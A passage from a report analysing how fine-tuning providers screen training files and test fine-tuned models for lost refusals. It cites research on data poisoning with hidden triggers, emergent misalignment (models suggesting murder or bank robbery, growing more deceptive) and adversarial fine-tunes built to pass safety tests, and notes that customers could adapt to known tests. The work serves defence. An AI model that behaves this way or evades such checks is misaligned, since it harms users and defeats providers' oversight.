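| Epochs | 5 | 3 |
| Times training shows a harmful example | 50 | 240 |

The logs have a much lower share of harmful examples but eight times as many of them, and training shows the model a harmful example nearly five times as often. A threshold of 100 examples flags only the first job. The closest published results to the second job come from Li and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on 50 harmful examples among 1,000 ordinary ones. Phi-3's refusals fell by more than half.

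Fifty different requests cover a wider range than 10 requests shown five times, but the number of passes over the data also has an effect. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama for longer on the same 100 harmful examples, their repair restored far fewer refusals. A provider that records only the size of the training file would miss this difference.

Whether a large job is safer depends on how much ordinary examples dilute harmful ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Their poisoned examples trained the model to comply with harmful requests when a hidden trigger was present, so the result may not apply to a general loss of refusal.

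Lee and colleagues' experiments allow a small but more direct comparison. Training on five harmful examples removed nearly all of Llama-3.1's refusals, whether they were used alone or mixed with 95 ordinary ones, so reducing the harmful share from 100% to 5% made little difference. However, the larger file may also have led to more weight updates, and a typical customer's logs would contain far more than 95 ordinary examples.

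Harmless examples probably do dilute the effect of harmful ones somewhat. Llama-2 refused more harmful requests after training on mixed files than after training on harmful examples alone, although those results came from different experiments. On current evidence, the number of harmful examples seems to be a better guide to risk for an unprotected model than their share of the file, so a provider should not treat a large file as safe merely because most of it is harmless.

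### A threshold of 100 in the hypothetical service

Suppose the hypothetical service runs 9,980 ordinary jobs and 20 harmful ones a month, and 30 percent of the ordinary jobs and 12 of the harmful ones have fewer than 100 examples. The threshold would then flag 2,994 ordinary jobs and 12 harmful ones, so only 0.4 percent of the flagged jobs would be harmful.

That is twice the rate among all jobs, so the rule is better than picking 3,006 jobs at random, which would find about six harmful ones. It is still far too imprecise to use alone. As a minimum job size, it would turn away almost 3,000 honest customers' jobs a month. If it were used to select jobs for review, it would require about 250 reviews for each harmful job a reviewer could find. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 500 hours a month, and the other eight harmful jobs would go ahead unreviewed.

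The result depends heavily on how many ordinary jobs are small:

| Ordinary jobs with fewer than 100 examples | Jobs flagged | Harmful jobs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,006 | 12 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 1,010 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 1% | about 112 | 12 | 11% |

Review would be manageable if only 1 percent of ordinary jobs were small. That seems unlikely at a provider that advises customers to start with 50 examples, but it could be true at one whose customers all upload long production logs. A provider could also lower the threshold, which would flag fewer honest customers but miss more harmful jobs.

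The figure of 12 harmful jobs is also the most optimistic part of the assumption. If the provider announces the threshold, or customers work it out from rejected jobs, malicious customers can submit larger files. The detection rate would then fall, while honest customers with small jobs would still wait for review.

### Size as one part of a risk score

A provider can still use size in a risk score, which combines several weak signs into an estimate of how likely a job is to be harmful. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives size its weight:

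odds after = odds before × P(small | harmful) / P(small | harmless)

In the example, 60 percent of harmful jobs and 30 percent of harmless ones are small, so a small training set doubles the odds that a job is harmful. This only raises a 0.2 percent chance of harm to about 0.4 percent, but the doubling can matter for a job that already looks suspicious.

Suppose file screening flags 90 percent of harmful jobs and 1 percent of harmless ones, regardless of their size. It then flags about 118 jobs a month, and size divides them into two quite different groups:

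| Flagged by screening | Harmless jobs | Harmful jobs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 examples | about 30 | about 11 | 27% |
| 100 examples or more | about 70 | about 7 | 9% |

A reviewer who started with the 41 small jobs would find about 11 harmful ones, compared with about six among 41 flagged jobs chosen at random. The provider could use file size to set the order of review without refusing anyone for having a small file.

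The size of a training set also helps the provider interpret the number of examples that screening flags. Suppose the screening tool flags 0.5 percent of harmless examples. A clean file of 5,000 examples would then have about 25 flags, while a clean file of 50 would usually have none. If the provider stopped every file with at least three flags, it would stop about one in 500 clean files of 50 examples and practically every clean file of 5,000. Three flags are therefore strong evidence that a file of 50 examples isn't clean, but almost no evidence of that for a file of 5,000.

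This calculation assumes that the tool's mistakes are independent. In a file of film dialogue like Cohen's, they probably cluster because the same kind of language recurs. A provider would need to measure how flags are spread across honest customers' files before setting a limit for each file size.

A provider would also need to decide what counts as one job. OpenAI lets customers use a previously fine-tuned model as the starting point for another job. An honest customer might train on 3,000 examples and later add 30 to correct a mistake. The second job is small, but the model has been trained on 3,030 examples in total. Counting examples across all of a model's jobs would avoid flagging this customer and give the provider a better estimate of how much harmful data the model may have been trained on.

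The guides do not report how large customers' jobs usually are, so the 30 percent in the example could be far from the true figure. OpenAI and Microsoft already test models after fine-tuning and could compare the test results with the size of each job. To settle whether a threshold is useful, a provider would have to publish:

- the distribution of job sizes, separately for harmless jobs and for jobs that it confirmed as harmful;
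- the number of epochs and the estimated harmful dose and share of each group;
- the detection rate and false positive rate at several possible thresholds;
- the number of harmful jobs that a size rule would catch after file screening had missed them.

The provider would need to use the same method to confirm that jobs are harmful, whatever their size. If it reviewed only small jobs, it would find harmful ones only among them, and the threshold would look better than it was. The provider would also need to report results from before and after customers learned of the rule, because a threshold that works on past jobs may stop working once customers know about it.

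## The case for testing every fine-tuned model before release

A provider that judges a fine-tuning job by the size or contents of its training file is predicting how the model will behave after training. It can instead test that behavior directly by training the model and then asking it harmful questions. OpenAI and Microsoft both run this kind of test after fine-tuning and block models that fail.

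Microsoft introduced its test in May 2024, when it opened GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public. AliciaFrame (2024) gave two reasons for it in the company blog post *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements*. Customers worried about catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task erases earlier learning, in this case the model's safeguards. Microsoft also wanted to stop people from adapting powerful models for malicious purposes. One test can serve both aims because it measures how the model behaves, whatever the customer intended.

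### What a check on the data cannot predict

The best argument for testing the finished model is that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, as Qi and colleagues found with Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. Even perfect screening would have passed that dataset, because it contained nothing harmful.

The rate of harmful responses also depends on the training settings, so two fine-tuning jobs that use the same file can produce models with very different rates. Testing the models can reveal this difference, which a check of the file would miss.

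Testing can also help providers avoid rejecting harmless jobs. Instead of rejecting a file like Ayala's for its violent text, a provider could train the classifier and test whether it helps anyone commit violence. Azure's current process doesn't allow this, because a job that fails the initial screening never reaches the model test.

A provider that freezes layers or repairs models also needs to test the resulting models. Lee and colleagues' detector missed most failed repairs. The researchers found the missed failures only by also sending harmful requests to the repaired models and counting the refusals.

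Only the provider of a fine-tuning service can require a model to pass a safety test before anyone uses it. Someone who downloads a model's weights can skip any test, but no one can use a hosted model until the provider deploys it. Customers can run their own tests, but a malicious customer has no reason to act on the results, and an honest one may not think to test. Microsoft lets customers choose automatic deployment, so a model can go live as soon as its fine-tuning job succeeds, before anyone at the customer's company has tried it.

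### How Azure tests a model

Microsoft runs its test as part of the fine-tuning job, after training ends and before the customer can deploy the model. Microsoft says it tests its base language models the same way. The system simulates a conversation with the fine-tuned model and looks for harmful answers in four categories: violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm.

Microsoft does not publish the prompts, but its description of the safety evaluations it offers customers suggests how the test might work. Microsoft says that these evaluations use one GPT-4o model fine-tuned to generate attacks on the customer's application, and another to label the risk in each answer as very low, low, medium or high. The fine-tuning test uses Azure's "built-in risk and safety metrics", so it probably scores answers in a similar way, although Microsoft does not say the two systems are identical.

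A model fails if it produces harmful content "at above an acceptable rate". Applying this rule requires two numbers for each category, the severity at which an answer counts as harmful and the share of harmful answers that Microsoft will accept, but Microsoft publishes neither.

When a model fails the safety tests, the customer gets a message that lists the categories it failed, such as violence and self-harm, and suggests reviewing the training data and resubmitting the job. Microsoft's sample message includes no scores and none of the offending answers, so the customer cannot tell whether the model failed narrowly or stopped refusing harmful requests altogether. Microsoft does not charge for the failed model's training run.

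Microsoft runs the evaluation in a private workspace for each customer, in the same geography as the customer's Azure resource, and does not store the training data for this purpose. This protects confidential data, but the service logs only the verdict, so nobody can later reread the model's answers to check whether the verdict was right.

Microsoft's guide describes no exemptions. Some customers have permission to change the content filters on their deployed models, but they cannot change the evaluation thresholds, which are separate. Ayala's organisation had permission to modify its filters, but its file still failed at the screening stage, and she asked whether the permission could cover training too. The guide dates from when GPT-4o was the most advanced model that Azure customers could fine-tune, so the terms for newer models may differ.

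Azure's test matters more as OpenAI winds down its own fine-tuning service. Microsoft announced that from April 2026 it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

### OpenAI's thirteen categories

OpenAI says in *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, that it runs safety checks on its own models, "including all fine-tuned models".

OpenAI's test covers 13 categories and has a pass threshold for each. The categories include hate, threatening harassment, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, violence, instructions for self-harm, propaganda, the disclosure of sensitive data, and advice on illicit acts such as shoplifting. The four categories in Microsoft's Azure test don't clearly cover explanations of how to shoplift or commit fraud, so a model that gives them might fail OpenAI's test and pass Microsoft's.

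Some of the definitions are broad enough that they could cover honest customers' models. OpenAI defines violence as content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", which would include most crime fiction. A publisher's model for drafting thrillers could meet that definition without helping anyone hurt a person. How often this happens depends on the test questions and the threshold, which OpenAI does not publish.

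OpenAI blocks a model from deployment if it fails even one category. The job's record shows which categories failed, and the customer can also retrieve details through the API. OpenAI suggests using these results to decide which kinds of behaviour to retrain. The school-app company, for example, could add examples of refusals in the failed category and try again. Detailed results also help a customer who means harm to adjust the next attempt, so a provider should keep track of repeated failures from one account.

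| | Azure | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | 4 | 13 |
| Rule for blocking | harmful answers above an acceptable rate | too many failed examples in any category |
| Pass marks published | no | no |
| What the customer learns | the categories that failed | the categories that failed, with details through the API |
| Charge for a job that fails the test | none | not stated in the guide |

Neither company relies on this test alone. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* lists it alongside content filtering and abuse monitoring, which continue after release. OpenAI also classifies live requests by risk, but it describes those classifiers for GPT-5 and later models. Its guide to supervised fine-tuning lists only versions of GPT-4.1, so the test before release may matter more for those models.

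### An absolute pass mark or a comparison with the original

A provider can block every model whose harmful rate is above a fixed limit, or every model whose rate has risen too far during training. The choice can reverse the verdict. Suppose the fixed limit is 8 percent and the largest permitted rise is 5 percentage points. Here are both rules applied to two of the models that Li and colleagues trained on ordinary data with the safety layers frozen:

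| Model | Harmful rate before | Harmful rate after | Fixed limit of 8% | Limit of a 5-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.8% | 9.6% | blocked | passes |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 0.8% | 7.1% | passes | blocked |

A fixed limit addresses the provider's main concern, which is how much harmful help the finished model gives. OpenAI's thresholds and Microsoft's acceptable rate both appear to be fixed limits. Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model shows what the customer's training changed. Microsoft offers customers this comparison side by side, and it can reveal that a model refuses far fewer harmful requests than the base model, even when it still passes the fixed limit.

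If a provider tests a fine-tuned model by comparison, it should compare it with the original model, because customers can fine-tune the same model repeatedly. If a customer retrains a model every month and its rate of harmful responses rises by 4 percentage points each time, every version passes a test that allows a 5-point rise over the previous version. After five months, the rate has risen by 20 points.

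Either rule also needs enough questions. Suppose the limit in one category is 10 percent and the provider asks 200 questions. If the answers are independent, a model with a true harmful rate of 8 percent would fail by chance about 12 percent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 12 percent would pass about 23 percent of the time. With 1,000 questions, the chance of wrongly failing the first model falls to about 1 percent.

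More categories create more chances to fail. If a harmless model has a 1 percent chance of failing each of 13 categories, and the errors are independent, its chance of failing at least one is:

1 − 0.99¹³ ≈ 12%

With four categories, the overall error rate would be about 4 percent. Errors in related categories, such as hate and threatening hate, probably occur together, which would lower both figures. Still, at a 12 percent error rate, the hypothetical service would block about 1,200 of its 9,980 harmless jobs each month. To keep the overall rate at 1 percent, the provider would need an error rate of about 0.08 percent in each category.

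### Which questions to ask, and how

A provider that uses a fixed set of questions can compare models fairly and repeat a disputed test. But customers who learn the questions can prepare for them, and a model that refuses those questions may still answer others.

Providers could generate test questions from templates. Fox (2025), who used Microsoft's testing tool on her own application, explained that it fills placeholders in question templates with random values and can produce hundreds of questions. Her example asks for up to 200 and sets a random seed, a number that makes the random choices repeatable. A provider could use a new seed for each fine-tuning job and record it, so that customers could not predict the questions but a reviewer could reproduce them.

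*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) proposes using an AI agent to audit each job instead of a fixed test set. The paper focuses on models that behave well under ordinary evaluation and become dangerous only in circumstances known to the attacker. An agent that can vary its questions is more likely to find such behaviour, but it would cost more, and two audits of the same model might reach different verdicts.

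The length of the test conversation also matters. A single question is easy to ask and score, but chatbot users often ask follow-up questions. Microsoft's testing tool supports single-question and multi-turn tests, and Fox would have used both for her application, which accepts longer conversations. Azure's fine-tuning test simulates a conversation, but Microsoft does not say how many turns it has.

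Microsoft tells customers to use a fine-tuned chat model with the same system prompt as in training, because it may otherwise perform differently. Refusals can also depend on the prompt, as they did in the models that Wang and colleagues trained with a secret prefix. A provider should therefore test each model both with the customer's system prompt and without it, since the customer may change the prompt after the test.

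### Checkpoints and appeals

Neither company's guide explains whether a completed job triggers a separate safety test of each of its three usable checkpoints.

Even if the final model passes a safety test, an earlier checkpoint may fail it. In Lu and colleagues' run on harmful data, further training sharply raised the rate of harmful responses, so the final model refused least and a pass would have covered the earlier checkpoints too. But refusal need not decline steadily on a mixed file, and a final model near the pass mark could pass by luck when an earlier checkpoint would not. Testing all three versions triples the number of tests. A provider could instead test the final model at once and each earlier checkpoint only if the customer asks to deploy it.

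Neither guide describes a right of appeal. The customer's remedy is to change the data and train again, which does not help if the data were not the problem. Microsoft's *Transparency Note for Azure AI Studio safety evaluations* supports some form of human review, since it advises customers to include human reviewers and warns that automated evaluations do not cover every risk.

An appeal could begin with a second test on new questions. The provider should combine the two sets of results, because letting the customer keep the better one would also give unsafe models a second chance to pass by luck. If the model still failed, a person could read its answers in the failed category. That reviewer would probably approve the thriller publisher's model and reject one that gave instructions for real violence.

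### When a dataset that had passed began to fail

Posts on OpenAI's developer forum show how a mistaken or broken safety test can harm customers. In the 2025 post *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a new fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 mini had failed. To look for the cause, the customer trained again on an older dataset whose model had passed, using the same seed and settings, and the new model failed too. The data consisted of users' questions about analysing data and plans for answering them, and seemed innocuous.

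Someone replied on the forum that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem, and advised waiting a day or two before retrying a rejected job. This suggests a fault on OpenAI's side, though the person did not say what it was. Chance could also be the explanation when a model is close to the pass mark. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that safety scores can change with the random seed in training and with the randomness of the model's answers. The customer had fixed the training seed, but the model's answers in the test could still vary.

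In *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, customers describe a safety test that failed to run. Their jobs ended with an error in an evaluation named "refusals_v3", in categories such as hate, illicit acts and sexual content. One customer was training GPT-4.1 nano on data unrelated to any of these. The customers received nearly identical replies about an update. One asked for release notes and was told there was no further information to share. Someone later posted that the error persisted and was asked for the job number so support staff could investigate.

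The problem, or a similar one, was still occurring in February 2026. The log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* shows 47 minutes of successful training on GPT-4.1 mini. The first attempt at the moderation evaluation ended in an internal error after 11 minutes, the second after another 30, and the job failed after the third. The customer asked whether the dataset was to blame, though the log showed an internal error and no policy violation.

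OpenAI's system handled these errors in the safer way, since a provider that released models whenever its safety test crashed would have no reliable safeguard. But it could have kept the trained model and repeated only the test. It could also have told customers that their model had not failed the safety test, because an honest customer who mistakes a crash for a failure may spend days removing harmless training examples.

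### The missing error rates

The forum posts cannot show how common such problems are, because customers whose models pass have little reason to post. OpenAI and Microsoft could calculate this, but their guides do not include what share of models the companies block, how many of those blocks are mistakes, or how many unsafe models pass.

The companies have a reason to keep exact questions and pass marks private, since these would help a customer who wanted to prepare a model for the test. That reason hardly applies to error rates, which would tell an attacker little about how to pass.

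A block rate alone would be hard to interpret. Suppose the hypothetical service blocked 300 of its 10,000 models in a month. Only 20 jobs are harmful, so at least 280 of the blocked models would come from other customers. Some of those blocks could still be correct, because ordinary training can remove refusals, and the company with the school app would want to know if that had happened. To estimate how many blocks were mistakes, the provider would have to retest a random sample of blocked models with more questions and have people read the answers. It would have to do the same with a sample of models that passed to estimate how many unsafe ones it had released.

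## How often tests after fine-tuning catch harmful models

OpenAI and Microsoft don't publish how many unsafe models their tests miss, so estimates have to come from outside research. The detection rate depends mostly on how a model is unsafe. A short test exposes models that answer almost any harmful request. Models are harder to catch if they have lost only some of their refusals through ordinary training, or if they give harmful answers to questions that refusal tests don't include. The hardest to catch are models that customers have trained to pass the tests.

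### Models that answer almost anything

After Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 10 harmful examples, it answered half of their harmful test requests. Suppose a provider asks such a model only 30 harmful questions and blocks it if it answers more than three (10 percent). If the answers are independent, the model has about a 1 in 240,000 chance of passing. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered more of the requests after fine-tuning, so it would be even less likely to pass.

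Standard benchmarks still detect this kind of loss in newer models. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) reports how six models responded to StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of harmful requests, after two methods of undoing safety training. The methods reduced refusal rates by 74.4 and 62.3 percent in ordinary instruction-tuned models, and by 29.3 and 45.3 percent in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

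Reasoning models refused less before fine-tuning, so their refusal rates had less room to fall. The smaller reductions therefore don't mean that these models are safer. A provider that blocks models whose rate of harmful responses has risen too far would be less likely to block a reasoning model than a provider that sets a fixed limit on that rate.

### Ordinary training and unstable scores

Ordinary fine-tuning produces less clear-cut cases. Kathleen Fraser and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada studied them in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on 14,624 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly, none of them about safety. They trained each model on each dataset five times with different random seeds, for five epochs each time, and kept a checkpoint from every epoch. A further experiment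 on Llama brought the total to 150 checkpoints.

They tested each checkpoint on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 harmful requests, 10 in each of 44 categories, from insults and fake news to terrorism. Another language model judged whether each answer gave substantial help. In earlier checks, this judge agreed well with people, scoring 81 percent on a measure that corrects for chance agreement.

Training on these harmless datasets substantially raised the harmful rate in all four combinations of model and dataset. Further epochs raised it more or left it at the higher level. The scores also varied with seemingly minor details. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama's harmful rate could be 73 or 82 percent depending on the random seed, a difference of about 40 requests. Llama's average score also rose with the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, but temperature had no clear effect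 on Mistral's score. Repeated tests of the same model also gave different results, which generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

A spread of nine points is a serious problem for researchers comparing two defences, but less serious for a provider, because models that score 73 and 82 percent would both fail any sensible pass mark. Noise changes the result only for models close to the mark, where a new training seed adds to the chance variation in the test itself. An honest customer could therefore train twice on the same file and pass only once.

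It is unclear how much safety training the two open models had before fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues describe them as instruction-tuned, but the model names and links in the paper are for the pretrained versions.

To find the cause of the damage, Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions and then trained it on its own answers. The harmful rate stayed much lower, and one epoch on the model's own Dolly answers even reduced it. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the novelty of the training data, and rather little from the training process itself. A customer whose examples read much like the model's usual answers may be at less risk than one who teaches it an unfamiliar style.

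Counting refusals also doesn't measure how bad the answers are. Two of the fine-tuned models received the same request for insults to use on a relative. One made a mild remark about the economy that scored 0.04 out of 1 for toxicity on Google's Perspective tool. The other produced a stream of abuse that scored 0.90. SORRY-Bench counted both answers as harmful.

Fraser and colleagues found the opposite problem when they used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the same datasets. The fine-tuned models answered fewer harmful requests than the original, but their answers included a threat to kill and a crude sexual insult, which the researchers had not seen from the original model. A model's score on a refusal test can therefore improve even when its worst answers become worse. The log of one job shows that OpenAI spent about 13 minutes evaluating the model against its usage policies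 before enabling it, and the researchers suspect that the company also applied safeguards during training or use.

### Harmful answers to harmless questions

A refusal test checks whether a model answers harmful questions. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described models that gave harmful answers to harmless questions after training unrelated to those questions. They called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in January 2026.

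Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a Spanish news article on the *Nature* paper, reports that the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as intended. The model also gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of questions unrelated to code, while the original gave none. When a user said she was fed up with her husband, it suggested hiring a contract killer. The rate of misaligned answers was 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1, according to Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*.

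The security flaws alone don't explain this. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes in its summary of the original work that training on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. One explanation is that the model picks up the bad intent that the answers imply, but researchers still disagree about the mechanism.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this effect at OpenAI and extended it from code to eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on each set of answers and tested them on 44 prompts that might bring out malicious behaviour. In every subject, training on either kind of wrong answer caused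 broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for file screening, because a content filter that looks for violent, sexual or hateful text would not flag a subtle error about brake fluid.

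The OpenAI researchers also found emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. Emergent misalignment must therefore involve more than the loss of refusal, which helps explain why a refusal test can miss it.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured refusal and misalignment side by side. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and tested the resulting 104 models on 3,202 items. The items covered eight kinds of behaviour, and for each test they left out items on the subject of the training data. They measured the change in each behaviour as a share of the room it had to get worse:

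shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 50 percent of cases before training and 70 percent after, the shift is 0.4, because the rate rose by 20 of the 50 percentage points available. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | Change in refusal rate | Shift in dangerous content | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | −6.3 points | 0.643 | 0.641 |
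| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.1 points | 0.275 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | −2.8 points | 0.172 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +2.5 points | 0.083 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +3.8 points | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | −1.6 points | 0.088 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.9 points | 0.032 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 points | 0.000 | 0.005 |

All three Gemma models refused slightly more often after training but also became considerably more deceptive. A provider that only counted refusals would have judged them a little safer. A provider that judged the content of the answers would catch Ministral, whose dangerous answers increased sharply although its refusal rate fell by only six points. It would be less likely to catch Gemma-4-31B unless it also tested for deception, which is not one of the four categories in Microsoft's test.

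These figures warrant some caution because Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, and the original models already had deception rates of 46 to 70 percent. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, which may explain some of its bad answers. The result for Qwen3.8-27B may be near zero because LoRA reaches less of that model's unusual architecture.

Even a test designed for emergent misalignment can miss it. The eight open models fine-tuned on insecure code scored an average of zero on the original study's main test, a set of eight open-ended questions, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18. The test is still reasonable as a rough check, because its scores correlated strongly with the overall shift across all 104 models (0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

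Providers hold the model's weights, so they can also examine its internal activity. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI split GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features and found one, which they call the toxic persona, that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Its activity distinguished the misaligned models from the others, sometimes before the models' answers showed anything wrong. They propose using such features as an early warning. They worked with models they had trained themselves, so their results don't give a false positive rate for customers' jobs.

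Honest customers may run into emergent misalignment less often than these experiments suggest. Most of the datasets consist of deliberately bad answers written by a language model. When the OpenAI researchers trained on data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. A customer who trained on bad data may also be able to undo the damage with a few hundred harmless examples, since 200 fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code.

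### What 300 clean answers prove

Suppose a fine-tuned model gets 300 independent test prompts and gives no harmful answer. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The provider can therefore be fairly confident that the model fails on less than about 1 percent of such prompts. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives roughly this bound, so a bound of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 prompts.

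A harmful-answer rate of 1% may still be too high. If users sent the model 10,000 such requests a month, a rate just under the bound would mean almost 100 harmful answers. The prompts also have to be independent, so a provider that makes 300 prompts by changing a few words in 10 templates learns much less than the formula implies. Asking each question only once can also miss harmful behavior, since one of the models that Fraser and colleagues trained refused a hateful request on one occasion and fulfilled it on another.

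The bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. If all 300 were openly harmful requests in English, it doesn't cover the model's advice to an unhappy spouse or its answers in another language. Testing 3,000 requests of the same kind would tighten the bound but not extend it to other questions. A provider with a limited budget would often do better to add new kinds of question than more of the same kind.

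### An auditor that reads the training file

Several studies have produced fine-tuned models that pass standard safety tests but still give harmful help to the person who trained them. To catch these models, the provider needs to know what to ask them, and the training file may contain clues.

That is the idea behind the auditing agent mentioned earlier. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, the following tools:

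- the training file, which it can read one example at a time, and a summary of the whole file by another model;
- the original and the fine-tuned model, to which it can send the same prompt and compare the answers;
- the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used as a test, either in their standard form or adapted to what the agent has found in the file;
- a programming environment for running Python code.

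The agent decides which tools to use and in what order. It ends each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider would flag any job that scores at or above a chosen threshold.

Egler and colleagues used OpenAI's service to train eight harmful models, each by an attack from the research literature, and five harmless ones. They audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, or 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones per set, and ran more than 1,400 audits in total. The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that flagged the model, at three false positive rates.

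| What the agent could use | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| File and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| File, models, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| File, models, file summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
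| File, models, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| File, models, adapted benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With all tools, the agent detected 56.2 percent of harmful models at a 1 percent false positive rate. The benchmark alone, the closest method here to an ordinary safety test, detected 19.4 percent. Access to the file accounts for much of the difference because the agent can form a suspicion from the examples and then test it on the model. Questioning the two models without seeing the file was almost useless.

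The results at the low false positive rates are erratic. Adding a summary of the file to the adapted benchmark reduced detection from 47.7 to 4.2 percent, and adding Python then raised it to 56.2 percent. The tools are unlikely to matter that much. In 100 audits of harmless models, a 1 percent false positive rate is a single false alarm, so one or two high scores for harmless models can raise the threshold and reduce detection. At a 5 percent rate, the four sets of tools that combine the file, the models and a benchmark all detected between 57 and 61 percent. The headline figure is a fair estimate of what the agent can do, but a provider shouldn't choose its tools by the small differences in the table.

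With all tools, the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. It did worst on attacks whose training data looked normal to a reader.

Combining audits made the results more consistent. Egler and colleagues ran 10 audits of the same model and gave the results to another agent, which could read the full records and investigate further. When only the file and the two models were available, this method detected 49.4 percent of harmful models without a false positive, compared with 5.6 percent for single audits.

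The agent had the most trouble with subtle damage that nobody intended. It gave high risk scores to a model trained on data about proteins and disease because it mistook the model's answers for medical misinformation. A model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Earlier experiments found that training on Alpaca can also weaken refusals. Egler and colleagues point out that a strong enough auditor can get even a harmless model to give harmful answers, so more persistent questioning produces more false alarms.

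Some of these alarms count as wrong only because the experiment classifies jobs by the customer's intention. If the aim is to keep weakened models out of use, the flag on the Kashmiri model may be correct. A provider could score intention and damage separately, then help an honest customer with the data instead of accusing them.

### Eleven of twenty harmful jobs

The hypothetical service has 20 harmful jobs and 9,980 harmless ones a month. At its best rates, the agent would catch 56.2 percent of the harmful jobs, or about 11, and wrongly flag 1 percent of the harmless ones, or about 100, so about one in ten of the jobs it flagged would be harmful.

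| Check | Harmful jobs caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only, 1% false positives | about 4 | about 100 | 4% |
| All tools, 1% false positives | about 11 | about 100 | 10% |
| All tools, 5% false positives | about 12 | 499 | 2% |

The stricter threshold is the better choice for this service because a looser one would catch only about one more harmful job while raising five times as many false alarms.

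The number of false alarms is the least certain part of the estimate. One false alarm in 100 independent audits would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.03 and 5.4 percent, or between 3 and 540 false alarms a month. But the audits were not fully independent, since they covered the same five models 20 times each. Real customers submit thousands of different files, and the agent might flag some kinds of legitimate job almost every time, as it tended to do with the protein data.

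The estimate for the harmful jobs is pessimistic in treating all 20 as attacks of the kind that Egler and colleagues chose because content moderation doesn't stop them. If 15 of the 20 instead came from customers with contaminated files, as in the earlier example, and all 15 models had openly stopped refusing harmful requests, a standard test should catch nearly all of those. The agent would catch about three of the remaining five.

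An audit with the file and both models took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120, so cost is not the main obstacle to auditing. Auditing all 10,000 monthly jobs would cost about $10,000 a month. The benchmark and the file summary would add to this, and running 10 audits per model would multiply the audit cost by 10.

### Later auditing methods

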